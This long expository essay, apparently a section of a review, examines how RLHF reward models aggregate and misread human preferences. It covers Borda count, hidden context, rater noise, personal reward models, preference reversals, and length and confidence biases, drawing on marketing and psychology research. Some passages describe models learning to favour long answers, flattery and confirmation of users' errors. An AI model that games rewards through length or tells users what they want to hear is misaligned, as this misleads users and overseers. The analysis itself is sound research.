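Borda count uses only each person's ranking. The accountants' utilities of 10 and 2 count as first and second place, and would count the same if they were 10 and 9.9. This matters most when a minority cares much more than the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 point of utility from reading about the grants and 20% gain 20 points, the average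 gain is 3.2 points. But responses that mention the grants lose 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot is trained to leave them out.

If the low-income students gained only 2 points instead of 20, the average would be a loss of 0.4 points, but every comparison would come out the same, so no training method could use such data to distinguish the two cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for people who always choose the option they value more. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves a similar result for noisy choices, as long as the data contain no information about who made them.

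Borda count does as well as average utility when the differences between raters add the same kind of random variation to every answer, independently of the others, because the two methods then rank the answers in the same order. Borda count also ignores how strongly people feel, which can prevent a few people with extreme preferences from deciding the result.

### Detecting disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues also looked for hidden context in data that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic, where some raters were asked to choose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. When a reward model is trained on both sets, its input doesn't include the rater's instructions. Siththaranjan's team tested such a model on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often it scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

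Their alternative method gives each answer a range of scores instead of a single one. In one version, the range is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and

P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

This version is Thurstone's law for independent fluctuations that can differ in size. A second version divides the scale into steps and gives each step a probability. With either version, a cautious developer can judge an answer by the low end of its range.

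| Reward model | Harmful answer scores higher | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both sets, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both sets, bottom of normal range | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both sets, bottom of stepped range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The stepped version roughly halved the failures but lost 2 points of accuracy on helpfulness. An answer that is helpful but harmful gets a wide range of scores with a low bottom end, because one group of raters likes it and the other doesn't. These tests measured only the reward models' scores, not the behaviour of a chatbot trained on them.

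This kind of caution works better for avoiding harmful answers than for handling differences in taste. In the mortgage example, the technical and simple answers each have a worst case of 0 and the mixed answer has a worst case of 2, so judging by the worst case would favour the mixed answer even more.

Siththaranjan and colleagues cite the voting theory from which they take Borda count, but their review of earlier research doesn't mention marketing. In that field, DeSarbo and colleagues had described the danger of pooling opposed groups 26 years earlier, and alignment researchers rediscovered it.

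### Strong preferences or careful answers?

If one group picks A over B 73% of the time and another picks it 88% of the time, the fitted score differences are about 1 and 2. The second group may care twice as much, or its answers may be half as random. Swait and Louviere (1993) warned in *The Role of the Scale Parameter* that marketing researchers often overlooked this ambiguity. Two groups with identical tastes will have part-worths of different sizes if one chooses more erratically.

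Swait and Louviere proposed a test of whether a single multiplier explains the difference between two groups' part-worths. Suppose students have part-worths of 1 for a lower price and 0.5 for a better zoom, and pensioners have part-worths of 2 and 1. Multiplying the students' values by 2 gives the pensioners' values, so the two groups trade price against zoom in the same way. If the pensioners' part-worths were 1 and 2, no multiplier would work, and the groups' tastes would differ. The test doesn't show whether a multiplier of 2 comes from stronger preferences or more consistent answers.

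This ambiguity can lead a reward model to pick the wrong answer. Suppose all raters see a gap of 2 points between two answers, but 60% prefer A and 40% prefer B. The raters who prefer A are in a hurry, with a noise scale of 4, so they choose A only 62% of the time. Those who prefer B are careful, with a noise scale of 1, so they choose B 88% of the time. A then wins just 42% of comparisons, and the reward model ranks B first even though most raters prefer A.

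The same data could come from raters who are all equally careful. The 60% might prefer A by only half a point while the 40% prefer B by 2 points. B would then have the higher average utility, and the reward model would be right.

Rater carelessness also distorts training if it varies by topic. If hurried raters judge poems and careful ones judge computer code, the model will underestimate the gap between good and bad poems, and training will improve the poems less than the code. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) lets the noise scale differ between prompts, but that scale still can't be estimated separately from the size of the rewards using choices alone.

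Some alignment researchers have adopted a remedy from research on consumer choice. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (Fiebig and colleagues, 2010) examined the idea that some consumers simply choose more randomly than others, so that all their part-worths shrink together. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, cite that work and give reward models a similar multiplier:

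P(A over B) = logistic(m(x) × (s(A) − s(B)))

Here x describes the rater, for example by age or education, and the multiplier m(x) is large for raters whose choices closely follow the shared scores. The program alternates between adjusting the scores and adjusting the multipliers. It also calculates confidence intervals, so a developer can pick the answer whose interval has the highest lower limit instead of the answer with the highest estimate. This is a clear case of repair, although standard reward models still treat all raters as equally reliable.

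Doubts raised in the older field apply here too. In *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, Hess and Rose argue that choices reveal only the product of the multiplier and the part-worths. They attribute any better fit from models with random multipliers to the more flexible patterns of taste these models allow, not to isolating the noise. They accept multipliers based on measured traits, as in the method of Liu, Lu and Sun, but warn that these can absorb differences in taste.

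Liu, Lu and Sun interpret a multiplier of zero or less as a sign that a rater is inexpert or even adversarial. But in a market where most people want low prices, customers who take a high price as a sign of quality could also get a negative multiplier. Similarly, a reward model that mostly reflects accountants' preferences could make beginners' choices look irrational.

According to Hess and Rose, a second kind of measurement could help separate noise from taste. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, propose using raters' response times. Their method uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence builds up at a rate v, equal to the difference in utility between the two options, until it reaches a threshold b for one of them. The chance of choosing the better option is then logistic(2bv).

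Suppose one rater has a preference strength (v) of 1 and needs an amount of evidence (b) of 1 before choosing, while another has a v of 0.5 and a b of 2. Both choose the better answer 88% of the time, but the second takes four times as long on average, so telling them apart requires response times as well as choices.

Echenique and colleagues prove that choices and response times together reveal a group's average preference, even if each anonymous rater answers only once. In simulations and on data from an existing study of choices between earlier and later rewards, their method worked about as well as if the threshold b were known, whereas estimates from choices alone stayed biased. But their main result assumes that all raters have the same b, so it doesn't allow for some raters being careful and others hurried. Response times for chatbot answers would also include reading time, and standard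 datasets don't record response times.

### Whose opinions do reward models reflect?

The first section's question about the president of South Africa came from PRISM, a dataset Kirk and colleagues released in 2024. It contains feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries on about 27,000 exchanges with language models. It also records the participants' age, education, religion and other characteristics, so researchers can study differences that anonymous comparisons hide.

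*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) used PRISM and American opinion surveys to examine seven publicly available reward models. Each model scored every possible answer to a question, and the logit formula turned its scores into percentages. Elle then measured how closely these percentages matched people's answers, from 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect match). For all PRISM respondents together, the match ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across the models.

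The choice of model affected the match more than the choice of demographic group did. But the models tended to favour the same groups, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 across 493 questions and 60 groups in the American surveys. The models best matched people from the South with less formal education. People earning under $30,000 also ranked higher than some religious groups and people with more extreme political views. Elle found no evidence that prompts could steer the models away from their biases.

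The pattern is hard to interpret because the unit of a reward model's scores is arbitrary. Halving all the scores would leave the model's ranking of answers unchanged but make the percentages calculated from them more even. A model with nearly even percentages will seem closest to groups whose members disagree, and furthest from groups with strong shared views. Some of the apparent bias against people with extreme politics could therefore come from the method. To check this, researchers could compare each result with the result for a model that gives every answer the same score.

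### Personal reward models

Recommender systems have always allowed for people liking different films. In *Collaborative Gaussian Processes for Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2012) applied the idea behind matrix factorisation to comparisons. They describe each person's preferences as a weighted sum of a few functions that all users share, an approach they credit to collaborative filtering. On real data, their method performed well against the leading alternatives for learning from many users.

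Researchers have since built reward models in the same way. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes one such method, low-rank reward modelling or LoRe, and uses it in a proposed system of "dynamic artificial democracy". One network reads an answer and produces several basic scores, and each person has a weight for each of them:

reward for person n = w₁ × (basic score 1) + w₂ × (basic score 2) + …

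Suppose one basic score measures technical depth and the other measures simplicity. The technical mortgage answer scores 1 for depth and 0 for simplicity, the simple one scores 0 and 1, and the mixed one scores 0.2 on both. Weights of 10 and 0 reproduce the accountants' utilities for these three answers, and weights of 0 and 10 reproduce the beginners'. A trainee accountant with weights of 5 and 7 would value the technical answer at 5, the simple one at 7 and the mixed one at 2.4, a ranking that neither group had.

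LoRe's advantage is that a new user has to answer only a few questions. Even the simplest separate reward model could need 4,096 weights for each person, while LoRe with five basic scores needs only five. LoRe can also evaluate an answer that nobody has rated, which matrix factorisation can't do for a film.

Liu and colleagues describe another method, in which a model computes a person's weights from information about that person. It can serve new users without asking them anything, but two people with the same recorded age and background get the same rewards, even if their tastes differ. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies whether a single model can infer a person's reward function from a few example choices, without fitting weights for that person.

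Learning a person's weights from their choices requires a record of which comparisons that person made. Suppose half of all raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Raters then split evenly on every pair, as they would if they all chose at random. Pairwise comparisons can't reveal hidden types of rater or correlated noise, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that rankings of at least three answers are necessary. In this example, such rankings would show that nobody puts B first.

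In the mortgage example, personal models would give everyone an answer worth 10, while the best single answer is worth 5.5 on average. Researchers have used a recommender method to solve this problem of averaging people with different tastes, at least where they can identify the raters.

### The case against personalisation

A personal reward model learns what a user approves of, even when the user is mistaken. Suppose a user believes that antibiotics cure colds and prefers answers that agree. If 90% of other raters know this is false, a pooled reward model will favour the correct answer. A personal one will learn to reward the error, the chatbot will repeat it, and the user will become more confident and approve of it again. The same process rewards flattery. Pooling does not prevent mistakes that most raters share, but it does stop each user from training a chatbot to confirm their own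 mistakes.

Personal models also have less data to correct for careless answers. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, some judgements reflect stable preferences, some weak ones, and some none at all. Three arbitrary clicks could change a personal model built on ten comparisons, but would hardly matter in a model built on 100,000.

One compromise is to personalise the style and difficulty of an answer but use the same standard of accuracy for everyone. This is difficult with learned factors because, as with the film vectors, the comparisons don't determine which axes correspond to recognisable qualities. One basic score may combine a friendly tone with agreement. Developers would probably have to train a separate model for accuracy, using expert judgements or checks against reliable sources.

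### Choosing a rule openly

Some decisions can't be left to each user. If a chatbot explains how to make a poison, people other than the user may be harmed, so a developer needs a common rule for when to refuse. Social choice theory studies how to combine individual preferences, including conflicting ones, into a group decision. It offers several methods, which give different results even in the mortgage example.

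| Rule | What comes first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | The answer that wins the most comparisons | Mixed |
| Copeland rule | The answer that beats the most rivals by a majority | Technical |
| Average utility | The answer with the highest average | Technical |
| Protecting the worst-off group | The answer that is best for whichever group likes it least | Mixed |
| Proportional shares | Each group's favourite, as often as the group's share of people | Technical 55% of the time, simple 45% |

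Xiao and colleagues show that taking a majority vote on each pair before training amounts to the Copeland rule. They also propose a standard of fairness between groups that is similar in spirit to proportional shares, and find that RLHF doesn't meet it.

No rule is best in every respect. As Echenique and colleagues recount, Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no voting procedure satisfies a set of basic efficiency and fairness conditions. One condition is that the order of two options shouldn't depend on a third. Borda count violates it in the mortgage example, where including the wordy answer puts the mixed answer ahead of the technical one. Average utility avoids Arrow's result because it uses the strength of preferences as well as their order, but it requires strengths that can be compared between people, which comparison data don't provide.

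Borda count can also reward dishonest voting. If all the accountants pretended to prefer the wordy answer to the mixed one, the mixed answer's wins would fall from 200 to 145, and the technical answer would come first with 165. Hired raters may have little reason to do this, but an organised group of users could do so if a developer trained a chatbot on their votes.

The strongest argument for openly choosing a rule for combining preferences is that a developer can't avoid having one. Fitting a single reward model to pooled comparisons applies something close to Borda count, whether or not anyone discussed it. Siththaranjan and colleagues pointed this out in 2023, and standard RLHF still uses the rule. Liu and colleagues still list as an open question whether a reward model should estimate average, subgroup, or personal utility, or some more robust combination.

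## Do people's answers to comparison questions show what they value?

Any rule for combining preferences depends on the assumption that people have preferences to combine. Reward models depend on it too, because they are trained as if each rater's click were a noisy measurement of the rater's utility. Psychologists began to doubt this assumption around 1970, when they found that people's answers changed systematically with the way a researcher asked. Many concluded that people often work out a preference while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. If so, changing the question could change what a chatbot learns, even with the same raters judging the same text.

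### Choosing a bet and pricing it

Some of the best-known evidence comes from an experiment at the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas. Slovic, who published it with Sarah Lichtenstein in 1973, describes it in *The Construction of Preference*. Gamblers considered pairs of bets like this one, with chips worth 25 cents each.

| Bet | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 11 in 12 | 12 chips | 24 chips |
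| Long shot | 2 in 12 | 79 chips | 5 chips |

Both bets gain 9 chips on average. The gamblers chose one bet from the pair and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each. They chose the two about equally often, but priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safe bet, 87% priced the long shot higher.

The prices people put on bets can contradict their choices between them, and an experimenter can profit from that. Suppose a gambler prices a long shot at 16 chips and a safe bet at 10, but would rather have the safe bet. The experimenter sells the gambler the long shot for 16 chips, takes it back in exchange for the safe bet, and then buys the safe bet back for 10. The gambler has lost 6 chips without playing either bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic showed that people who stuck to such answers could lose money this way repeatedly.

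The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding in 1979. They listed thirteen possible flaws in the earlier experiments and designed a study to address them, but the reversals still occurred. Other economists later eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, but few raters work under such conditions.

In 1990, Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman looked for the cause of these reversals. Between 40% and 50% of their participants' answers were reversals, and only a tenth of those came from circular preferences. The main cause was that people overpriced the long shot. Slovic's explanation is that a question about dollars draws people's attention to the dollars on offer. When the prizes were things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners, reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

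Choosing has a bias of its own, which Slovic calls the prominence effect. In one study, people considered two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When they had to choose, 67% took the programme that saved more lives. Other participants saw the same problem with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally good. Their answers implied that only 4% would choose the programme that saved more lives. People who choose can pick whichever option is better on the most important feature, which is easy to do and justify. Filling in a number makes people weigh one feature against the other. Neither method gives better evidence of the true preference.

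### Is there a stable preference underneath?

Plott later proposed that people have consistent preferences but need practice and incentives to discover them. On this view, reversals are beginners' mistakes. Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, recounts Kahneman's reply that Plott used psychology only to explain errors, as if rational choices needed no explanation. When Sugden and several colleagues tested Plott's idea, they found that people often kept violating the standard theory even after repeated practice, sometimes in markets, with real money.

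Newer evidence suggests that practice helps somewhat. In the online experiment reported in *Preference discovery* (2025), participants sampled fictitious goods to find out how much each was worth to them. They learned most of these values but not all, and their choices reversed mainly in the early rounds. However, the researchers had assigned the values, so participants had something to discover. That may not be true of people judging whether an answer about abortion is neutral enough.

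Marketing researchers have a practical reason to believe in stable preferences, because customers go back to the same products. Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift, in *The Synthesis of Preference*, agree with Itamar Simonson that psychologists overstated their case by designing experiments to produce surprising effects. They add that many of these effects depend on stable preferences. For example, a clearly worse camera can act as a decoy only if people already prefer more zoom to less. *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), a reply to Simonson, argues that the two views are compatible.

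Kivetz and colleagues cite a formula by Tversky and Simonson that combines them:

V(x, S) = v(x) + θ × g(x, S)

Here v(x) is the stable value of option x, g(x, S) is what the situation S adds to it, and θ is the weight of the situation. Suppose answer A has a stable value of 2 and answer B a stable value of 1, but the screen layout favours B by 3 points. If θ is 0, the logistic formula predicts that 73% of raters will choose A. If θ is 0.5, B leads by half a point and the prediction falls to 38%.

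A reward model learns V. If all its data come from one screen layout and one set of instructions, nothing in the data separates v from g. Developers can separate them only by asking about the same answers in more than one way.

### Ratings against rankings

Hritik Bansal, John Dang and Aditya Grover ran a test of this kind for language models in *Peering Through Preferences* (2023). They collected scores for single answers and choices between pairs, then checked whether raters chose the higher-scoring answer. The two formats disagreed in about 60% of cases for both human and AI raters. That figure depends partly on how one counts ties, so it isn't directly comparable with the casino results.

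The pattern of disagreement resembles the prominence effect. People gave higher scores to answers dense with information, but put more weight on accuracy when they compared two answers. The format also affected which trained model looked better. A model trained on rankings beat one trained on ratings when evaluators compared answers, but not when they scored answers one at a time. A developer who trains and tests with the same format would not notice this effect.

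Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* says that almost everyone trains on pairwise rankings and keeps any ratings as extra information. It also lists the axioms that would justify a single utility scale and concludes that essentially none of them hold in RLHF, because preferences drift and depend on framing. The field has thus kept the assumption of a fixed preference even though at least some of its leading researchers are aware of the problem. Comparisons are still a reasonable choice, since scores drift too, but they are one of several ways to ask.

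### Asking the same question twice

Recommender researchers found that unstable answers limit how accurately an algorithm can predict ratings. They cite *Recommending And Evaluating Choices In A Virtual Community Of Use* (Hill, Stead and colleagues, 1995) as early evidence that a person may rate the same item differently on different occasions. No algorithm can predict such changes. *Estimating the Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems*, a study of users of a commercial film site, calls the lowest error any algorithm could reach the "magic barrier".

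Repeated ratings can be used to estimate the barrier, the typical error that even a perfect model of people's opinions would have. Suppose each rating is a stable opinion plus independent noise with a standard deviation of σ. The difference between two ratings of the same film has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. If people's two ratings typically differ by 1 star, σ is 0.71, so the barrier is 0.71 stars. The target for the Netflix Prize was 0.86, so noise of that size would have left little room for improvement.

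Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues (2009), in *Rate it again*, used repeated ratings to clean the training data and so improve the recommendations. Averaging two ratings cuts the noise by a factor of √2, but it can't remove an error that a person makes both times.

Reward models face a similar limit. Ouyang and colleagues found that the raters who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and Bai and colleagues reported that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63% of the time. InstructGPT's reward model correctly predicted 72% of the choices made by the raters it learned from and 70% of those made by other raters.

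It is hard to say whether 72% is good. If a share p of raters prefers the more popular answer in every pair, two randomly chosen raters agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

If raters pick the more popular answer with the same probability on every pair, 73% agreement between raters implies that this probability is 0.84, so a perfect model could predict 84% of choices. But agreement would also be 73% if raters were unanimous on 46% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest. A perfect model would then predict only 73% of choices, and InstructGPT's reward model would already be close to that limit.

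Agreement between raters also doesn't show whether people disagree with one another or answer inconsistently themselves. Telling these apart requires asking the same rater the same question again.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* looked for cases where a person had scored the same or nearly the same text more than once, using two datasets with scales of about 100 points. One of them, PRISM, had 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges where the same person had scored both exchanges. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of those pairs (20%). One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100.

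PluriHarms, a dataset of judgements about how harmful various requests are, includes three pairs of requests that mean the same thing in different words. A rater's scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version.

The researchers then sorted 44 unstable PRISM judgements of identical text by cause. They classed 25 as "non-attitudes", a term from opinion research for answers that people give without having an opinion, and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. We can infer little about ratings in general from these proportions, because the 44 cases include only judgements that changed by 15 points or more. The researchers also relied on the content of the text, counting a change as a non-attitude if the text gave people no obvious reason to care,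 as with a greeting. But a greeting's score may also have changed because PRISM's participants often scored several models' replies side by side, and a plain greeting may look better next to a poor reply than next to a charming one.

The most worrying result is that less consistent raters in PluriHarms gave harm scores 13 points lower on average, and leaving them out reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The researchers take this as evidence that inconsistency skews scores in one direction rather than averaging out. But part of the pattern may come from the scale, because a rater who gives 100 to every dangerous request can't be inconsistent, while one who uses the middle of the scale has room to vary. The researchers leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

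Raters who have no preference do limited damage when they click at random, because their clicks cancel out in a large dataset. They do more harm when their clicks follow a rule. Suppose 100 raters compare a short, accurate answer with a long, vague one. Forty have a real opinion and prefer the short answer by 30 to 10. The other 60 have none, and 42 of them pick the long answer because it looks more thorough. The long answer wins by 52 to 48, and the reward model learns to favor it because of raters who had no preference.

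### What the questionnaire adds

Conjoint researchers found that a survey's design could change how important a feature appeared. In the early 1980s, for example, Dick Wittink and colleagues documented the number-of-levels effect, in which a feature seems to matter more if the survey divides the same range of values into more levels.

Suppose a respondent ranks four cameras that cost $200 or $400 and have a 2× or 5× zoom, always preferring the cheaper camera and using zoom only to break ties. If the best camera gets 4 points and the worst gets 1, the $200 cameras average 3.5 points and the $400 ones 1.5, a gap of 2. The gap for zoom is 1, so price accounts for two thirds of the two gaps combined. Adding prices of $267 and $333 makes eight cameras. The gap between the cheapest and most expensive cameras grows to 6 points while the gap for zoom stays at 1, so price now accounts for 86%, even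 though the person's taste hasn't changed. The arithmetic of rankings is enough to produce this effect, but researchers have also suggested that people pay more attention to features that vary more.

Raters could show a similar effect, because answers may come in dozens of lengths but be only right or wrong, and guidelines may have a page on accuracy but only a line on tone. This lesson seems neglected, but researchers could test for the effect by giving two groups of raters the same answers and dividing a different criterion into more parts in each group's guidelines.

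Seeing a predicted rating also influences the rating people give. Dan Cosley and colleagues tested this on a film recommender in *Is Seeing Believing?* (2003). They asked users to re-rate films and showed some of them predictions that had been secretly raised or lowered. The new ratings moved towards the false predictions. A recommender that displays its predictions may appear more accurate than it is, because it has influenced the ratings used to test it.

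This kind of anchoring could affect alignment data whenever raters see an AI system's judgment before giving their own. Stiennon and colleagues guarded against a related problem by having raters interpret each summary before seeing the post. Researchers have done little to test for anchoring in raters, although the experiment would be as simple as Cosley's.

Fatigue is another old concern. In 1996, Richard Johnson and Bryan Orme compared early and late answers in commercial choice studies. People answered later questions faster and about as reliably, but they gave more weight to price and less to brand. Consistency checks alone would have missed this change, since people can apply a simpler rule consistently. Raters who judge hundreds of answers may similarly come to rely on features they can see at a glance, as some of Ziegler and colleagues' raters apparently did when they looked for copied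 sentences. Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, observes that reward models treat each judgement as independent even though a rater's preferences may shift during a long session. Developers have largely neglected this old lesson too, though they could check for such shifts by fitting one model to the start of every session and another to the end.

### Choices without consequences

Most conjoint respondents never receive the product they choose, so a careless or flattering answer has no consequences for them. Ding, Grewal and Liechty (2005), in *Incentive-aligned conjoint analysis*, tested whether this matters by asking diners in a Chinese restaurant to choose between dinner specials. Some diners made hypothetical choices, while others made choices that affected what they would eat and pay for. The answers with real consequences predicted later choices better than the hypothetical ones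 did.

A company usually can't make every product in a survey. *An Incentive-Aligned Mechanism for Conjoint Analysis* (Ding, 2007) describes a method that needs only one real product. Researchers use a person's answers to calculate how much that person would pay for it, then draw a price at random. If the price is lower than the calculated value, the person buys the product at that price. Suppose an iPod package is worth $180 to someone. If their answers imply a value of $220, they may have to buy it for $200. If their answers imply $140, they may miss the chance to buy it for $160. Answering honestly is therefore the best strategy. The method predicted purchases of iPod packages substantially better than an ordinary survey did.

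*A simple mechanism to incentive-align conjoint experiments* (2010) tested an easier version that uses a person's answers to rank the possible rewards. This version predicted about as well, and participants preferred it.

In conjoint research, one of the most effective ways to get answers that reflect what people value is to give them a real stake in their choices. This method is among the least used in alignment. Paid raters rarely have a stake in the answers they judge, since they don't cook the recipe or file the tax return. Paying them a bonus for agreeing with other raters doesn't solve this, because it rewards them for guessing what others will say. Researchers could come closer by recruiting people who need an answer, letting them use it, and asking again once they know how it turned out. Chatbot companies already ask users to choose between two replies. These users at least have questions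 of their own, but they usually choose before finding out whether the advice works.

### Length and a confident tone

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Goyal and colleagues found that longer answers explained a large part of the rise in reward during RLHF training. Training with a reward based solely on length reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over models that had only learned to imitate good answers. Longer answers often contain more useful information, so preferring them isn't always a mistake, but a reward model can easily learn to favor length whether or not the extra text is informative.

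The influence of a confident tone on raters is harder to defend. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo had models write answers in more and less assertive styles, and compared crowdworkers' judgements with more careful ones. Crowdworkers noticed fewer factual errors when the tone was assertive, and their overall preferences gave too little weight to factual accuracy. Asking raters to mark errors separately doesn't solve the problem, because tone affects that judgement too. Hosking and colleagues also found early signs that training on human feedback makes models more assertive.

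Reward models can exaggerate what they learn from raters. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2025) tested them on pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as length, jargon or vagueness. The models favoured the answer with more of that feature in over 60% of cases, and their choices conflicted with people's about 40% of the time.

Such matched pairs, like a conjoint design, separate the effects of qualities that usually occur together. In ordinary training data, long answers also tend to be more detailed and better organised, so nobody can tell which of these qualities raters liked.

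Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from anonymous models, now does something similar with its existing votes. It adds length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry model as features with their own weights. Suppose one chatbot beats another 60% of the time, a score difference of 0.41, and its greater length accounts for 0.25. With the remaining difference of 0.16, it would win about 54% of the time if the answers were equally long. This use of an older method brings length bias closer to being fixed than the other problems discussed here. However, the adjustment also removes credit for detail that readers found useful, and no such correction exists for a confident tone that hides mistakes.

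### Good results or good decisions?

Unlike someone comparing cameras, a rater comparing clips of an agent has to decide what to judge. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people prefer the clip in which the agent collects more reward. In *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions* (2022), W. Bradley Knox and colleagues questioned this and proposed that people judge how good the agent's decisions were, given its situation. They measured this by regret, which is how much less reward the agent's choices earned than the best possible behaviour would have.

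Suppose a delivery robot loses 1 point for every step and gets 50 points at its destination. In one clip it takes three steps towards the destination, and in another it takes three steps away. It doesn't reach the destination in either clip, so both rewards are −3 and the usual formula predicts an even split between raters. But after the second clip, the robot needs three steps to get back to where it started and three more to get as far as it did in the first. The regret is therefore 6 for the second clip and 0 for the first. With a noise scale of 1, the regret model predicts that more than 99% of raters will choose the first clip.

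Knox and colleagues collected people's judgements of clips from a simple delivery game, and the regret model predicted those judgements better than the reward model did. Rewards learned with the regret model also produced better behaviour. The game was small enough for the researchers to calculate the best possible route, but the equivalent calculation for a robot in a kitchen is much harder.

The distinction between reward and regret doesn't matter when raters compare two complete answers to the same prompt. The best possible answer is the same for both, so subtracting one regret from the other leaves only the difference in reward. The distinction matters again when raters compare parts of a long task, such as two AI agents halfway through different repairs to a program. Conjoint analysis offers no remedy because it compares products, such as cameras, that don't make decisions.

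### Which checks do alignment teams use?

Published protocols give only a partial answer. Lambert calls data collection the most opaque part of post-training, and names NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets as the best examples of open human preference data with a documented method. OpenAI published InstructGPT's full instructions to raters in 2022 and later deleted them, though Lambert recovered a copy. A typical contract for human data costs about $500,000, and developers throw away much of the data from the first batches while they work out what to ask for.

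| Check in conjoint studies | What it can detect | Use in alignment | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout questions | Scores that fail to predict new choices | Standard | Repaired |
| Repeated questions | People who change their answers | Missing from widely used datasets | Neglected |
| Real stakes | Answers that differ from what people would really choose | Rare | Neglected |
| Randomised order | A preference for whatever comes first | Common with AI judges, but seldom documented for people | Partly repaired |
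| A "none of these" option | Choices between options that nobody wants | Varies between datasets | Partly kept |

Holdout questions can't replace the other checks. If raters favour long answers in the training data, they will favour them in the holdout data too, and a model that has learned this bias will get a better accuracy score for it.

The response scale also varies. Anthropic's early eight-point scale had no midpoint, so raters with no preference had to lean one way. Other teams use five points with a tie in the middle. Unlike the "none" option in a conjoint study, a tie doesn't show whether the rater would reject both answers, which may be equally good or equally useless.

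Alignment teams put work into selecting and instructing raters. OpenAI, for example, tested applicants for the InstructGPT project partly on how closely their judgements matched the researchers'. This probably screened out careless people, but it also screened out careful people who disagreed with the researchers. For HelpSteer, at least three people rate each item, which measures how much they disagree with each other but not whether each would give the same answer a week later.

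Repeated questions would take little of a rater's time. If a rater judges 200 pairs a day, ten repeats would be 5% of the work. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* recommends small sets of repeated items for this reason, but warns that they can't detect every problem. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Both could answer the repeats with perfect consistency, and a developer might build a personal model for each rater when the question needed rewriting.

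### Are preferences the right target?

Some critics think that AI systems should aim at something other than preferences, so better surveys would not satisfy them. Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues make the fullest case in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argue that people don't behave as if they were maximising a utility function, and that rationality doesn't require them to. Many values can't be traded against each other on one scale, and a preference is often only the result of weighing reasons in a particular situation. A model trained on these preferences learns nothing about the reasons behind them, so it may get a new situation wrong.

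Economists have long raised related doubts. Amartya Sen argued in 1973 that what people choose is not the same as what they prefer, and Albert Hirschman pointed out in 1984 that people also have preferences about their preferences. A smoker may want a cigarette and wish they didn't. When people compare two answers, their choices record what they want, unless researchers ask what they wish they wanted.

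Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, which the people it affects would negotiate and agree on. A medical assistant would aim to give advice that meets the standards of good medical advice, whether or not the patient enjoyed reading it. This would address some of the failures above, because the standard for a good diagnosis includes accuracy but not length or confidence.

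Somebody still has to write the standards and judge whether an answer meets them, and those judgements can depend on wording, order and fatigue as much as any others. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* applies its criticism to written constitutions and AI judges as well as to ordinary comparisons, because all of them rely on people's judgements. Negotiation would also bring back the conflicts between groups that make it hard to combine preferences.

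The reply shows that every target depends on human judgement, but some questions are easier to answer well than others. A second person can check the answer to "Does this dose exceed the recommended maximum?", whereas "Which reply do you prefer?" leaves the rater to decide what matters. Replacing the second question with several like the first gives raters less room to construct a preference on the spot, though someone must still decide how much each answer should count.

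Slovic describes a similar proposal that he, Robin Gregory and Lichtenstein made in research on environmental policy. They argued that surveys about the value of a wetland should not pretend to uncover a price that people already have in mind. Researchers should work as architects, "not as archaeologists", and help people go through each consideration and build a judgement they can defend. For alignment, this would mean asking raters for fewer and slower judgements, with recorded reasons, on the questions where they are least likely to have a settled view. It would also give whoever runs the process considerable influence over the result.

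Kahneman suggested a more modest test in his correspondence with Sugden: let people choose between their own conflicting answers. In an informal study, he and his colleagues asked people whether they would buy a theatre ticket after losing one, and after losing the same amount in cash. People who first refused to replace the ticket often changed their minds after considering the cash question, but those who started with the cash question kept their answer. People seemed to regard the cash question as the better guide to what they wanted.

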